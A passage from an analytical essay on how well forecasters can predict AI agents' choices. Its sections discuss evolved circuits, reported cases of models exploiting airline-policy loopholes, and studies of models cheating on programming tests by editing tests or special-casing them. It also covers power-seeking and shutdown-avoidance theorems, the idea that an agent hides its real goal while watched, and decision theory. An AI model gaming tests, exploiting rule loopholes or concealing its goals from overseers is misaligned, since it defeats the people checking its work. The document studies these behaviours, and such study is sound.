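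Now suppose the person is in bed and has no use for the light. A forecaster lists two options, flipping the switch and leaving it alone, and predicts the second. But the person has heard the prowler and flips the switch to scare them off. The forecaster listed both options but was wrong about what flipping the switch would do.

Using a permitted action in an unexpected way is an example of reframing, which also covers reading a goal or rule in a way the forecaster didn't expect. An action may have a physical effect that the forecaster didn't model. Permitted steps may combine into something the rules were meant to prevent. An outcome may also satisfy the wording of a goal without being what anybody wanted.

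### Circuits that worked as radios

A program can search for a circuit by trial and error. It sets up random circuits on reconfigurable hardware, scores how well each one works, and combines and alters the better ones to make the next generation. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used this method to find a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit had a hundred logic cells in the corner of a chip and no clock to time the signal. A string of 1,800 bits set every connection and function, so Thompson knew exactly which options the search had.

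After about 4,100 generations, the circuit worked perfectly. Thompson then held cells at constant values to see which ones the circuit needed. Holding certain cells constant severely degraded the circuit, even though no path of connections led from them to the output. Thompson suggested that they might affect their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. A forecaster working from the wiring diagram would have expected these cells to make no difference.

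*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), by Bird and Layzell, describes a later experiment with a stranger result. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times per second. The search could connect ten transistors in any arrangement using programmable switches. Random circuits hardly ever oscillate, so Layzell also rewarded strong output, even if it was only noise.

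Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably, by amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and the signals were steady enough over the two milliseconds of measurement to earn a good score. The radio in Arbital's tic-tac-toe example is hypothetical and transmits signals, whereas these real circuits only received them.

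The fixed-choice argument requires the forecaster to know what each option is worth to the agent, and here the forecaster did not. Layzell knew which connections were possible and had written the scoring formula, but could not tell from these what a given circuit would do in a room full of computers. The formula also contributed to the problem because it rewarded amplification without oscillation.

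A finer list of switch settings would not have helped, since each switch was either open or closed. A more detailed model of the physics might have helped, but only if it included the right details. Bird and Layzell report that their simulated circuits didn't oscillate, even though the simulation included all the stray capacitance (unintended storage of charge) they expected in the real circuit.

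In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while the oscilloscope used to measure them was plugged in. Other circuits stopped oscillating when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. They worked again only if the program reset the switches in their original order. A list that included the switching order would have distinguished the working circuits from the failures, but there was little reason to record that order before the failures occurred.

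Thompson explains that designing such a circuit on paper would take equations for every piece of metal and silicon in it. Engineers instead divide a system into parts and restrict how the parts can affect each other. This suggests that a forecaster may do better by simplifying the situation than by adding to the list.

These searches found the physical effects by testing thousands of circuits on real hardware, without needing to understand the effects, so they are an imperfect model of a planning agent. An agent that could not run such tests would have to work out the effects in advance. A superintelligent agent might be able to do that, but the experiments don't show how often.

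### Changing a ticket that the rules said could not be changed

τ2-bench, a test from the company Sierra, has AI models handle simulated customer-service requests. In the airline section, the policy forbids changes to basic economy bookings, and the test expects a model to refuse them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, describes two ways in which the model got customers their new flights anyway.

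The model found two ways around a rule against changing basic economy flights. One was to cancel the booking and make a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification". The other used a rule that let customers change their cabin class. The model upgraded the customer from basic economy to a class that permitted flight changes, then changed the flight, and sometimes moved the customer back down afterward. It wrote in its reasoning that this "would be within policy!"

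The list of options was wrongly assumed to be complete. It included each step but not the plans that combined the steps. The test was apparently designed with only two possibilities in mind, changing the booking directly and refusing to change it.

A more detailed list would have caught this case. Suppose the model can perform six kinds of operation on a booking. There are 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 sequences of up to three operations, and a program could check whether any of them puts a basic economy passenger on a different flight. This works because the effects of each operation are written down and the sequences are short.

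Anthropic found that broadening the rule was a simpler solution. When the policy's stated purpose was to prevent any path to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes. A rule against a result covers sequences of actions that nobody has thought of, as long as the agent follows the rule.

The test marked the loophole answers as failures. After Anthropic corrected this and other problems in the airline section, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%. The loopholes probably don't explain the whole increase, because the older Claude Opus 4.1 also gained almost 15 points. According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original version of the airline test, 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems with grading or wording. So a failing mark on tests like these is weak evidence that the model did something wrong.

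### Meeting the wording of a goal

Specification gaming is when an AI system scores well by doing something that its developers or users did not intend. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measures it in eight settings, five of which involved no coding. In one of the three coding settings, a model had to summarize three articles, but one of the files was empty. The scoring program checked only that there were three answers of 200 to 500 characters. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read this program and then made up a summary of the missing article.

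A forecaster could have listed the model's main options, which were to report the problem, leave the summary out or invent one, and could have known how the program would score each. The forecaster could still have been wrong about what the model would do by assuming that it wanted to give the user accurate summaries, since a model with that goal would not have invented one. Even a forecaster who thought the model wanted only a high score could not have predicted the invention with confidence, because a 200-character note explaining that the file was empty would also have passed.

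All the leading models in the study gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. The researchers also compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve their reasoning. The training increased the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%.

It can be hard to tell gaming from an honest mistake. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, a test might require the answer 3 where the instructions imply 2. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions and not to edit the tests, so a model could pass only by cheating. On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one expected answer was wrong and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. On shorter problems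 with one wrong answer, it cheated only 2.9% of the time.

Some more recent models cheat at higher rates and others at lower ones. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited successful attempts at another set of programming tasks, SWE-Bench Pro. They confirmed cheating on 24% of the tasks for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Claude Fable 5, 11% for Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra. Many of the cheats involved finding the official solution in a project's version history. The researchers caution that the models may not all have had the same access to that history, so the lower rates do not necessarily mean that the newer models have better goals.

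*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) concludes from three runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on each of 20 tasks that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. That conclusion is too broad. Luo and colleagues cite an audit by the software company Cursor, which found that the same model had looked up the original project's solution in 57% of 731 attempts.

### Banning one method at a time

Even if a forecaster lists the known ways to cheat and the developer bans them, Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that the model can't be relied on to do the task honestly. Even their loosest instructions told the models not to edit the tests. Some models edited them anyway, and others found three ways to cheat without doing so. The first was to write programs that recognized the test cases, and the second was to write programs that gave different answers depending on how often the test had called them. In the third,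 a test required a value to equal two different pieces of text, so GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any text.

Banning one method may achieve little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that passing the tests is worth 10 to an agent and stopping honestly is worth 0. Effort and risk subtract 1 from that value if the agent edits the tests, and 2, 3 or 4 if it uses one of the other three methods. An effective ban on test edits reduces the agent's gain only from 9 to 8, because it can switch to the next method. It will stop honestly only if the ban covers every method that would give it a gain above 0.

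Luo and colleagues encountered this problem when they blocked access to a solution in a project's version history. Repeating the recorded cheat no longer worked, so the repair seemed successful. But the computer still held a readable copy of the hidden test, and a model read it in one of seven new attempts. After the researchers removed the copy, no model reached the protected material when they ran the task again. They limit this result to the models and number of attempts they tested, and don't claim it proves that no other route exists.

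Changes that didn't depend on listing every method worked better for GPT-5, although not always:

| Change | Type of task | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Real software projects | 66% | 54% |
| A way to stop and ask for a person | Real software projects | 54% | 9% |

The strictest instructions told the model to stop if the tests were wrong and not to write code designed to get past them. Like the broader airline policy, they ruled out a result rather than a method. But OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33% of the time on the short problems under these instructions, so a forecaster can't assume that a broad rule will work for every model.

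Letting the model stop and ask for a person gave it another option but made its behavior more predictable. Without that option, the model had to keep trying each time it got a message that its program had failed. The option reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the particular exploit available in each setting. This almost eliminated gaming in a simulated sales job but had less effect on the programming tasks. They point out that developers would probably not know all the exploits in advance, so such instructions might work less well in real use.

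### Reframings that serve the user

An unexpected use of a permitted action may be what the user wants. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.5, quoted in dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025), called the cabin upgrade an "insightful (and legitimate)" solution. The system card described the behavior more cautiously, as following the letter of the instructions rather than their spirit.

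The better description depends on the reason for the rule. Suppose the airline forbids changes to basic economy tickets so that people who want flexibility will pay for it, and the upgrade costs $60. A customer who upgrades and then changes flights has paid for the flexibility, so the airline has little reason to object. If the model then moves the customer back to basic economy and the airline refunds the $60, the customer has changed flights for free, which the rule was meant to prevent.

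Preventing reframings can also make honest work harder. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original tasks, which had correct tests. Luo and colleagues cut off internet access in a task to reconstruct a robot's design, because three models had passed by downloading an existing description. Each model then made three new attempts, and the only success was by Claude Fable 5, which solved the task honestly by working out the joints from the shapes of the robot's parts.

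## Uncertainty about the agent's goals

A forecaster who knows every option and all of its effects still can't predict an agent's choice without knowing what the agent wants. An agent that wanted as few paperclips as possible would press neither of the buttons that make them. Knowing that the agent is highly intelligent doesn't help much. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal (a goal pursued for its own sake). For example, a superintelligent agent could want only to count the grains of sand on an island.

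Bostrom nevertheless describes three ways to predict what such an agent will pursue. The first relies on its design. If the designers can give an agent the goal they choose, a forecaster can predict that it will pursue that goal, perhaps before anyone has built it. The cheating on programming tests shows how this can fail, since the developers presumably wanted models that follow instructions. The second relies on inheritance. A software copy of a human brain might keep the person's motivations, though the copying or later enhancements could corrupt them.

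The last way of predicting the agent's behavior doesn't require knowing its final goal, because some things are useful for a wide range of final goals. An agent usually has to stay switched on to achieve much, and it has to keep its present goals to go on pursuing them. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources also help with most projects. Bostrom calls these five things convergent instrumental goals. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to check and recheck the count, if it had no better use for them.

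An agent won't always try to preserve its goals or become more intelligent. It might change its goals to win the trust of possible partners who will deal with it only if they can see that it values keeping its word. It might also forgo more intelligence when the gain isn't worth the resources it takes. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain.

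Bostrom also warns that convergent instrumental goals don't make an agent's behavior easy to predict. A forecaster may be able to predict that the agent will seek resources but not how, because it might find ways that nobody has thought of. A forecaster might do better when the agent has only a few known options, if an agent with an unknown goal is more likely to take the option that brings more resources.

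### Drawing desires at random

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, starts with a result that seems discouraging. For any two options with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires make the first option better and infinitely many make the second better. To see why, call the options *a* and *b*, and let *X* be a set of outcomes that is more likely under *a*. Suppose the agent values every outcome in *X* at *x* and every other outcome at a lower number *y*. Then

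EU(*a*) − EU(*b*) = (*x* − *y*) × [P(*X* | *a*) − P(*X* | *b*)]

Both factors are positive, so the agent prefers *a*. The same is true for every pair of numbers with *x* greater than *y*, and swapping the two numbers gives an agent that prefers *b*.

This rules out certainty, but one option could still be much more likely than the other. To find out whether it is, Gallow randomly assigns the agent a value for every complete way the world could turn out. Each value is independent of the others, and all their distributions are symmetric around the same average.

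In a single choice between two options, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either. This is true even if one option would make it rich and the other would destroy it, because an agent that will never make another choice has no use for money unless it happens to like having it.

With three or more options, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. Suppose one option leads to a known outcome, while two others each lead to one of two further outcomes with equal probability. The value of the certain option is a single random draw, but the value of each gamble is an average of two draws, which tends to be closer to the middle. The best of three options is usually an extreme one. If the values follow a normal distribution, the certain option is best about 37% of the time and each gamble about 32%. (The certain option is also the most likely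 to be the worst.)

That is a small advantage, and Gallow proves that no option can be very unlikely when there are only a few. If the agent might care about which option it takes as well as where the option leads, each of *n* options has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. With three options, this minimum is 25%, so a forecaster who knows nothing about the goal can't be more than 75% sure of an exclusion forecast.

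Gallow finds two more biases when the agent has a series of choices. One is toward options that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent will see five prizes, one per day, and can take only one. If each is equally likely to be its favorite, it will pass up the first day's prize 80% of the time.

The agent is also biased toward keeping its present desires. Suppose it will choose between *a* and *b*, but can first change its desires so that it will choose *a*. It would do this only if it preferred getting *a* with new desires to getting either *a* or *b* with its old ones. If these three outcomes are equally likely to be its favorite, the probability that it keeps its desires is two-thirds.

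Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence. A bias toward more choices can lead an agent to risk death. For example, an agent might have to choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette, with the same choice again after every round it survives. Playing leads to more possible choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option.

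Random desires are an odd model of a goal, though. Under this model, an agent could love a world with 1,000 paperclips and hate the same world with 1,001. Most goals that people can describe are more regular than that, which matters when predicting whether an agent will want resources. For example, an agent that wants more of almost anything that takes energy to make has a use for energy. Gallow's results show how little a forecaster can predict while knowing nothing about an agent's goal, but forecasters usually know a little about it.

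### Power as a range of possible outcomes

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a more favorable answer for power, which it defines in terms of lotteries. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. An agent has more power in one situation than in another if it can bring about every lottery available in the second situation and at least one more.

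Tarsney also generates goals at random, but with weaker assumptions than Gallow's. His main assumption is that swapping the values of any two outcomes gives an equally likely goal. He proves that an agent with such a goal is more likely to choose a situation that gives it more power than one that gives it less. This is because the agent can still do anything it could have done with less power, and for some goals it can do better.

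In some cases the forecaster can be certain which set of lotteries the agent will choose without knowing its goal. Suppose the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction. The larger set then contains a lottery that improves on the best one in the smaller set by shifting a little probability from an outcome the agent likes less to one it likes more. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will therefore choose the larger set.

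The argument seems to cover survival if the agent doesn't care whether it is idle or dead. A destroyed agent has only one lottery, and a surviving agent could presumably get the same one by doing nothing. Some agents might care, though, and for them the two outcomes differ. Gallow allows for such preferences and Tarsney's main results do not, which explains part of their disagreement. The same issue came up with Sen's cake eater, whose choices looked consistent or inconsistent depending on how finely an observer described the options. Tarsney grants that no choice would be certain if agents could have any attitude toward their own actions, though he thinks power might still be the more likely choice.

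A bigger limitation is that one set of lotteries seldom contains another, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose.

His proof uses two situations, which are easiest to follow with four outcomes. In one, the agent can remove any outcome it likes, and the other three become equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. Suppose the agent values good outcomes at 1 and bad ones at 0:

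| Agent's goal | Remove one outcome | Favor one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are good | 1 | 5/6 |
| Only one outcome is good | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the power to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants the power to promote the one good outcome. A random agent's likely choice of situation therefore depends on which kind of goal is more common, and we can't work that out from the concept of power.

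An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it could get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximizes expected utility can do better than that, whatever it wants. Absolute power is probably impossible, but the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would be almost as attractive.

An attempt to get such power might fail, so the agent's choice also depends on how good its alternatives are. Suppose an agent values success at 1, failure at 0, and leaving things as they are at 0.4. It will try if its chance of success is above 40%. If it values leaving things as they are at 0.9, it will try only if its chance is above 90%. Tarsney concludes that convergent goals may predict little in a world with many competing powers, where nobody can hope for anything near absolute power and pursuing power is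 risky. The forecast is most reliable for an agent that has a good chance of taking control, so waiting to see it confirmed would be dangerous.

### Shuffled rewards and shutdown

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the best-known theorem on this subject. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, collects a reward in each, and follows the best possible rule, or policy, for what to do in every state. They take an assignment of rewards and shuffle it among the states in every possible way. The theorem compares sets of long-run situations the agent could end up in. Under certain conditions, if one set contains a relabeled copy of another, at least as many shuffles make it best to end up in the first set as in the second.

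Suppose an agent can end up in any of four states, including shutdown, and stay there forever. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in six. In the other 18, an agent that cares about its average reward in the long run will avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, the player might die by going left but could reach thousands of situations by going another way. Most ways of shuffling rewards among these outcomes make it better to stay alive, although few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

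Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only optimal policies in finite models, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. Thorstad (2024) objects in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that we can't use a theorem that assumes almost nothing about designers to predict what will happen when they use their judgment.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that shuffling the values an agent assigns to its options reveals little about the agent. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If he could also blackmail or murder her, many more shuffles would rank a crime highest, but he would be hardly any more likely to commit one.

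He also imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 27 states and there are three others, the highest reward is in Dreamland in 90% of shuffles. It is more plausible that an agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another than that designers could get most agents to retire there. If the agent does see little difference, the number of states was never a good guide to what it would do.

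This is a strong objection to treating shuffles as probabilities. Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that language models are unlikely to have badly misaligned goals. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give tumors to every living person to cure cancer faster, and it refused for good moral reasons. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do. GPT-5, for instance, often cheated on programming tests despite strict instructions not to. A forecaster needs evidence from the agent's behavior to estimate how likely each goal is.

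### Three goals and one answer

A forecaster who doesn't know an agent's goal can still predict its choice if every plausible goal favors the same option. This is more likely when the agent has few options, but its choice then reveals less about its goal.

Suppose a report contains an error, and an AI system reviewing it can either disclose the error or say nothing. The developers already know about the error and will mark the answer. They think the AI has one of three goals. It may want reports to be accurate, it may want high marks, or it may want to stay in use so that it can later acquire computers for a project of its own. All three goals favor disclosing the error. In another test, the AI believes that nobody else knows about the error and that reporting it would count against the AI:

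| Possible goal | Probability before testing | Developers know about the error | AI believes nobody else knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate reports | 60% | Disclose | Disclose |
| High marks | 30% | Disclose | Say nothing |
| Staying in use | 10% | Disclose | Say nothing |

The developers can predict the answer to the first test with certainty, provided that their list of goals is complete. For the same reason, they learn nothing from it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the AI wants accurate reports after it discloses the error is

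(0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.6

which is what it was before. Repeating the test a thousand times wouldn't change it.

The developers are less sure what will happen in the second test, so they can learn more from it. If the AI discloses the error, it must want accurate reports. If it says nothing, the probability that it wants high marks rises to 75% and the probability that it wants to stay in use rises to 25%. This test works only if the AI believes that nobody else knows about the error. If it suspects that the developers planted the error, it again has reason to disclose it, whichever of the three goals it has.

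A test with two answers can at best divide the possible goals into two groups. Identifying one goal among 1,000 would take at least ten such tests, even if they were perfect. Asking the AI to write a free-form review might separate the goals faster, because each goal could lead to different wording, but the developers would find it much harder to predict what the AI would write.

Strong predictability, in which observers can rule out every decision but one, is therefore not evidence that they understand the agent. Developers could predict an AI's answers perfectly throughout testing without learning its goals.

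### Inferring a goal from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out an agent's goal from its behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell recognized in 2000 that the same behavior can be the best possible for many different goals. At the extreme, if an agent values all outcomes equally, every action is as good as any other.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every utility, for instance, doesn't change which option is best. If the agent always chooses the best option for its goal, observers can resolve much of the remaining ambiguity by watching it in many environments where actions have different consequences and eliminating the goals that don't fit its choices.

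*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that inferring an agent's goals from its behavior is much harder when observers don't know how rational the agent is. It divides an agent into a reward function, which represents its goal, and a planner, which turns the goal into behavior. Any goal is compatible with any behavior if the planner is strange enough. A chess player who keeps winning may want to win and play well, or may want to lose and consistently pick the wrong moves for losing.

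Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so more observation can't resolve the uncertainty about the agent's goal. The observer can predict every action and still not know the goal. Someone watching a chess champion is in the opposite position, because they know the champion is trying to win but can't predict the moves.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the goal. A program for a player who wants to win and plays well needs only a small addition to describe one who wants to lose and always does the opposite of what would help them lose. Other bad explanations are shorter than the sensible one. For example, the planner could ignore the goal and produce the observed behavior,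 or the agent could want nothing except to do what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about the planner or the goal that they can't get from observation.

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about inferring human goals. A superintelligent agent's goals are easier to infer in one respect, because a forecaster who knows that the agent is very good at achieving its goals can rule out the possibility that it won a game while trying to lose. The remaining ambiguity is closer to the kind Ng and Russell described, which observers can reduce by watching the agent in more environments.

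But the agent may know it is being watched. If the observers will shut down any agent that wants to acquire computers for its own project, an agent with that goal does best by acting as if it had a different one. This behavior is optimal for its real goal, so the observers can't identify that goal by assuming the agent is rational. To tell the goals apart, they would need to see what the agent does when it believes nobody is watching, and it may be very hard to make a superintelligent agent believe that.

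### Whether AI systems have one goal

So far we have assumed that the agent has a single stable goal, known or unknown. Real AI systems may not have one. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time.

Hägele and colleagues gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into bias and variance. A model's error is all bias if it always picks the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, while much of the error is variance if its answers are scattered. They define error-incoherence as the variance divided by the total error, so it runs from 0 for perfectly consistent mistakes to 1 for completely inconsistent ones.

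The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, and the tasks included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. Errors became less coherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this, because when Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, the longer attempts were considerably less coherent but similarly accurate.

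Capability had a mixed effect on how coherent the errors were. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and less coherent errors on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues predict that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Their measure doesn't show that larger models are less predictable overall. Suppose a small model has a total error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and a large model has a total error of 0.10, of which 0.05 is variance. The larger model's answers vary half as much, but its error-incoherence is 50% rather than 25% because its consistent error is smaller by an even larger factor, at 0.05 rather than 0.30.

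Scattered answers also don't prove that a model lacks a stable goal. A student who wants to pass an exam but doesn't know an answer might guess differently on each attempt. On hard questions, the measure can't distinguish changing goals from ignorance, and a superintelligent agent would know much more. The models were from 2025, and the largest Qwen3 model in the comparison had 32 billion parameters, so extending the trend to a superintelligent agent would be a guess.

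If an AI's goal does vary, a forecaster may still predict its choice when all the goals favor the same option. Suppose the goal of the AI reviewing the report varies from one occasion to the next, with the probabilities in the table. The AI will always disclose an error that the developers know about, but it will disclose an error only 60% of the time when it believes nobody else knows about it. If its answers vary because it makes random mistakes, however, even the prediction that it will disclose the known error will sometimes be wrong.

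## Choices that depend on a predictor or an opponent

When the result of an agent's choice depends on what somebody else has predicted or will do, a forecaster may know the agent's goal, both of its options and every payoff, and still not know which option it will take. The forecaster then also needs to know the agent's decision theory.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent that wants only money sees a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left that box empty. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version (*Functional Decision Theory*, 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the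 time.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent takes the option. Taking one box is strong evidence that the predictor expected it, so the values are:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

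Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theory evaluates a choice only by what it causes. The opaque box is already full or empty, and the agent's choice can't change that. If the box is full with probability *p*, taking it alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. Taking both dominates because it is better whether the box is full or empty.

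The two sides agree about the payoffs and the predictor's record, and that the choice can't affect the boxes. They disagree about whether the agent should use the same *p* for both options. The dominance argument needs act-state independence, which failed for the student deciding whether to study because studying makes passing more likely. In Newcomb's problem, the choice is evidence about the state but doesn't cause it. Causal theorists think the argument works as long as the choice doesn't influence the state, and evidential theorists disagree.

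The theories conflict even if the predictor is barely better than chance, because with these payoffs evidential decision theory recommends taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. At 99% accuracy, the conflict disappears if the million is replaced with $1,001. By the evidential calculation, one box is then worth about $991 and both boxes together about $1,010, so both theories recommend taking both boxes. A forecaster could predict that choice without knowing which of the two theories the agent follows.

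Knowing that an agent follows causal decision theory may not be enough to predict its choice either. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) defends taking both boxes when the predictor relies on statistical patterns in people's behavior, which is feasible today. Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the agent's thoughts, and that the agent then couldn't tell whether it was the real one or the simulation. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the real box. Suppose the agent thinks both possibilities are equally likely and cares about the real agent's money. Taking one box then has a 50% chance of causing a gain of $1,000,000, while taking both has a 50% chance of causing a gain of $1,000. Causal decision theory therefore recommends one box in this case, so a forecaster also has to know how the agent thinks the predictor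 works.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, both get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Suppose an agent plays against an exact copy of itself in another room.

These are the same four amounts as in Newcomb's problem, with the copy's choice in place of the prediction. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because defecting earns $1,000 more whatever the copy does. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, because the copy will almost certainly make the same choice. So two causal agents get $1,000 each, and two evidential agents get $1,000,000 each.

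Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third theory, functional decision theory. Under this theory, an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, given that a copy or an accurate predictor is working through the same procedure. The agent therefore cooperates with a copy and takes one box.

Functional decision theory differs from evidential decision theory in the smoking lesion problem. In this hypothetical, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both lung cancer and a love of smoking. Standard evidential decision theory recommends not smoking, because smoking would be a sign of having the lesion. Functional decision theory recommends smoking, because the lesion isn't based on a prediction of anyone's decision, and so the theory treats the cancer as independent of the choice.

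| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Dilemma against a copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Don't smoke | Smoke |

Knowing which decision theory an agent follows is not always enough to predict its choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that, in Newcomb's problem, agents who know their own beliefs and desires learn nothing more about the prediction from their choice. Under his version of evidential decision theory, they therefore take both boxes.

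### Whether greater capability would settle it

A more capable agent knows more facts and works out more of their consequences, but the two sides in Newcomb's problem agree on the facts. This is a good reason to doubt that capability alone would lead every agent to the same decision theory.

One argument for convergence is that agents who take one box end up richer, and a sufficiently capable agent that wants money would notice this. Causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that anyone who took one box would have had $1,000 more by taking both. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) points out that many theorists have strong opinions about which theory is best here but don't specify an objective measure of performance. One-boxers come out $979,000 ahead if the measure is the average wealth of agents who follow a theory, while two-boxers come out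 $1,000 ahead if it is how much the choice adds to what the boxes already make available. A superintelligent agent could calculate both figures and would still need a reason to prefer one measure.

Partial convergence seems more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a causal agent would accept a binding commitment to take one box if it came before the prediction, since the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. An agent able to rewrite itself could make such a commitment without help. But it would have no causal reason to give up the $1,000 if the predictor had examined it before the rewrite. The forecaster would therefore need to know whether the agent rewrote itself before or after the predictor examined it.

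### Language models on Newcomb-like problems

Oesterheld and colleagues tested language models on these questions in 2024. Epoch AI describes their dataset as 407 questions with objectively correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends, and 130 without, about what the model itself favors. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Oesterheld and colleagues found that models that did better on the questions with correct answers agreed more with evidential decision theory on the others.

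Anthropic found the same pattern in its recent models, and agreement with evidential decision theory also rose when a model used more computation to answer. But evidential and functional decision theory rarely give different answers to the dataset's questions. In 102 transcripts, Mythos 5 worked out what functional decision theory or a closely related theory would recommend. In 90, it concluded that this matched the evidential answer, and it always gave that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that the two differed, and it followed functional decision theory in 10.

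This is some evidence for convergence, at least among models with similar training. It is weaker evidence of what the models would do if something were at stake. In one transcript, Mythos 5 recognized the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and worked out the "expected answer" before giving it.

Training could instead push models toward causal decision theory. Anthropic mentions an argument that reinforcement learning may do this because it selects for actions that cause high reward. Suppose a developer trains a model on the dilemma above, pairing each attempt with another chosen at random, and half of the attempts cooperate. Cooperators earn $500,000 on average and defectors earn $501,000. Defectors keep this $1,000 advantage however many attempts cooperate, so training reinforces defection until every attempt defects and earns $1,000.

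An informal test in early 2026, *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, asked seven leading models for their personal answers to Newcomb's problem. All seven took one box, although about 39% of philosophers in a 2020 survey took both. When the tester reduced the $1 million prize to $1,001, only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both. Grok and DeepSeek each calculated that one box was worth about $990 and both about $1,010, but Grok still took one. None of the three theories recommends one box on those figures. A forecaster who relied on the theories' agreement would have predicted Grok's answer wrongly, although a few conversations per model can't show how often this happens.

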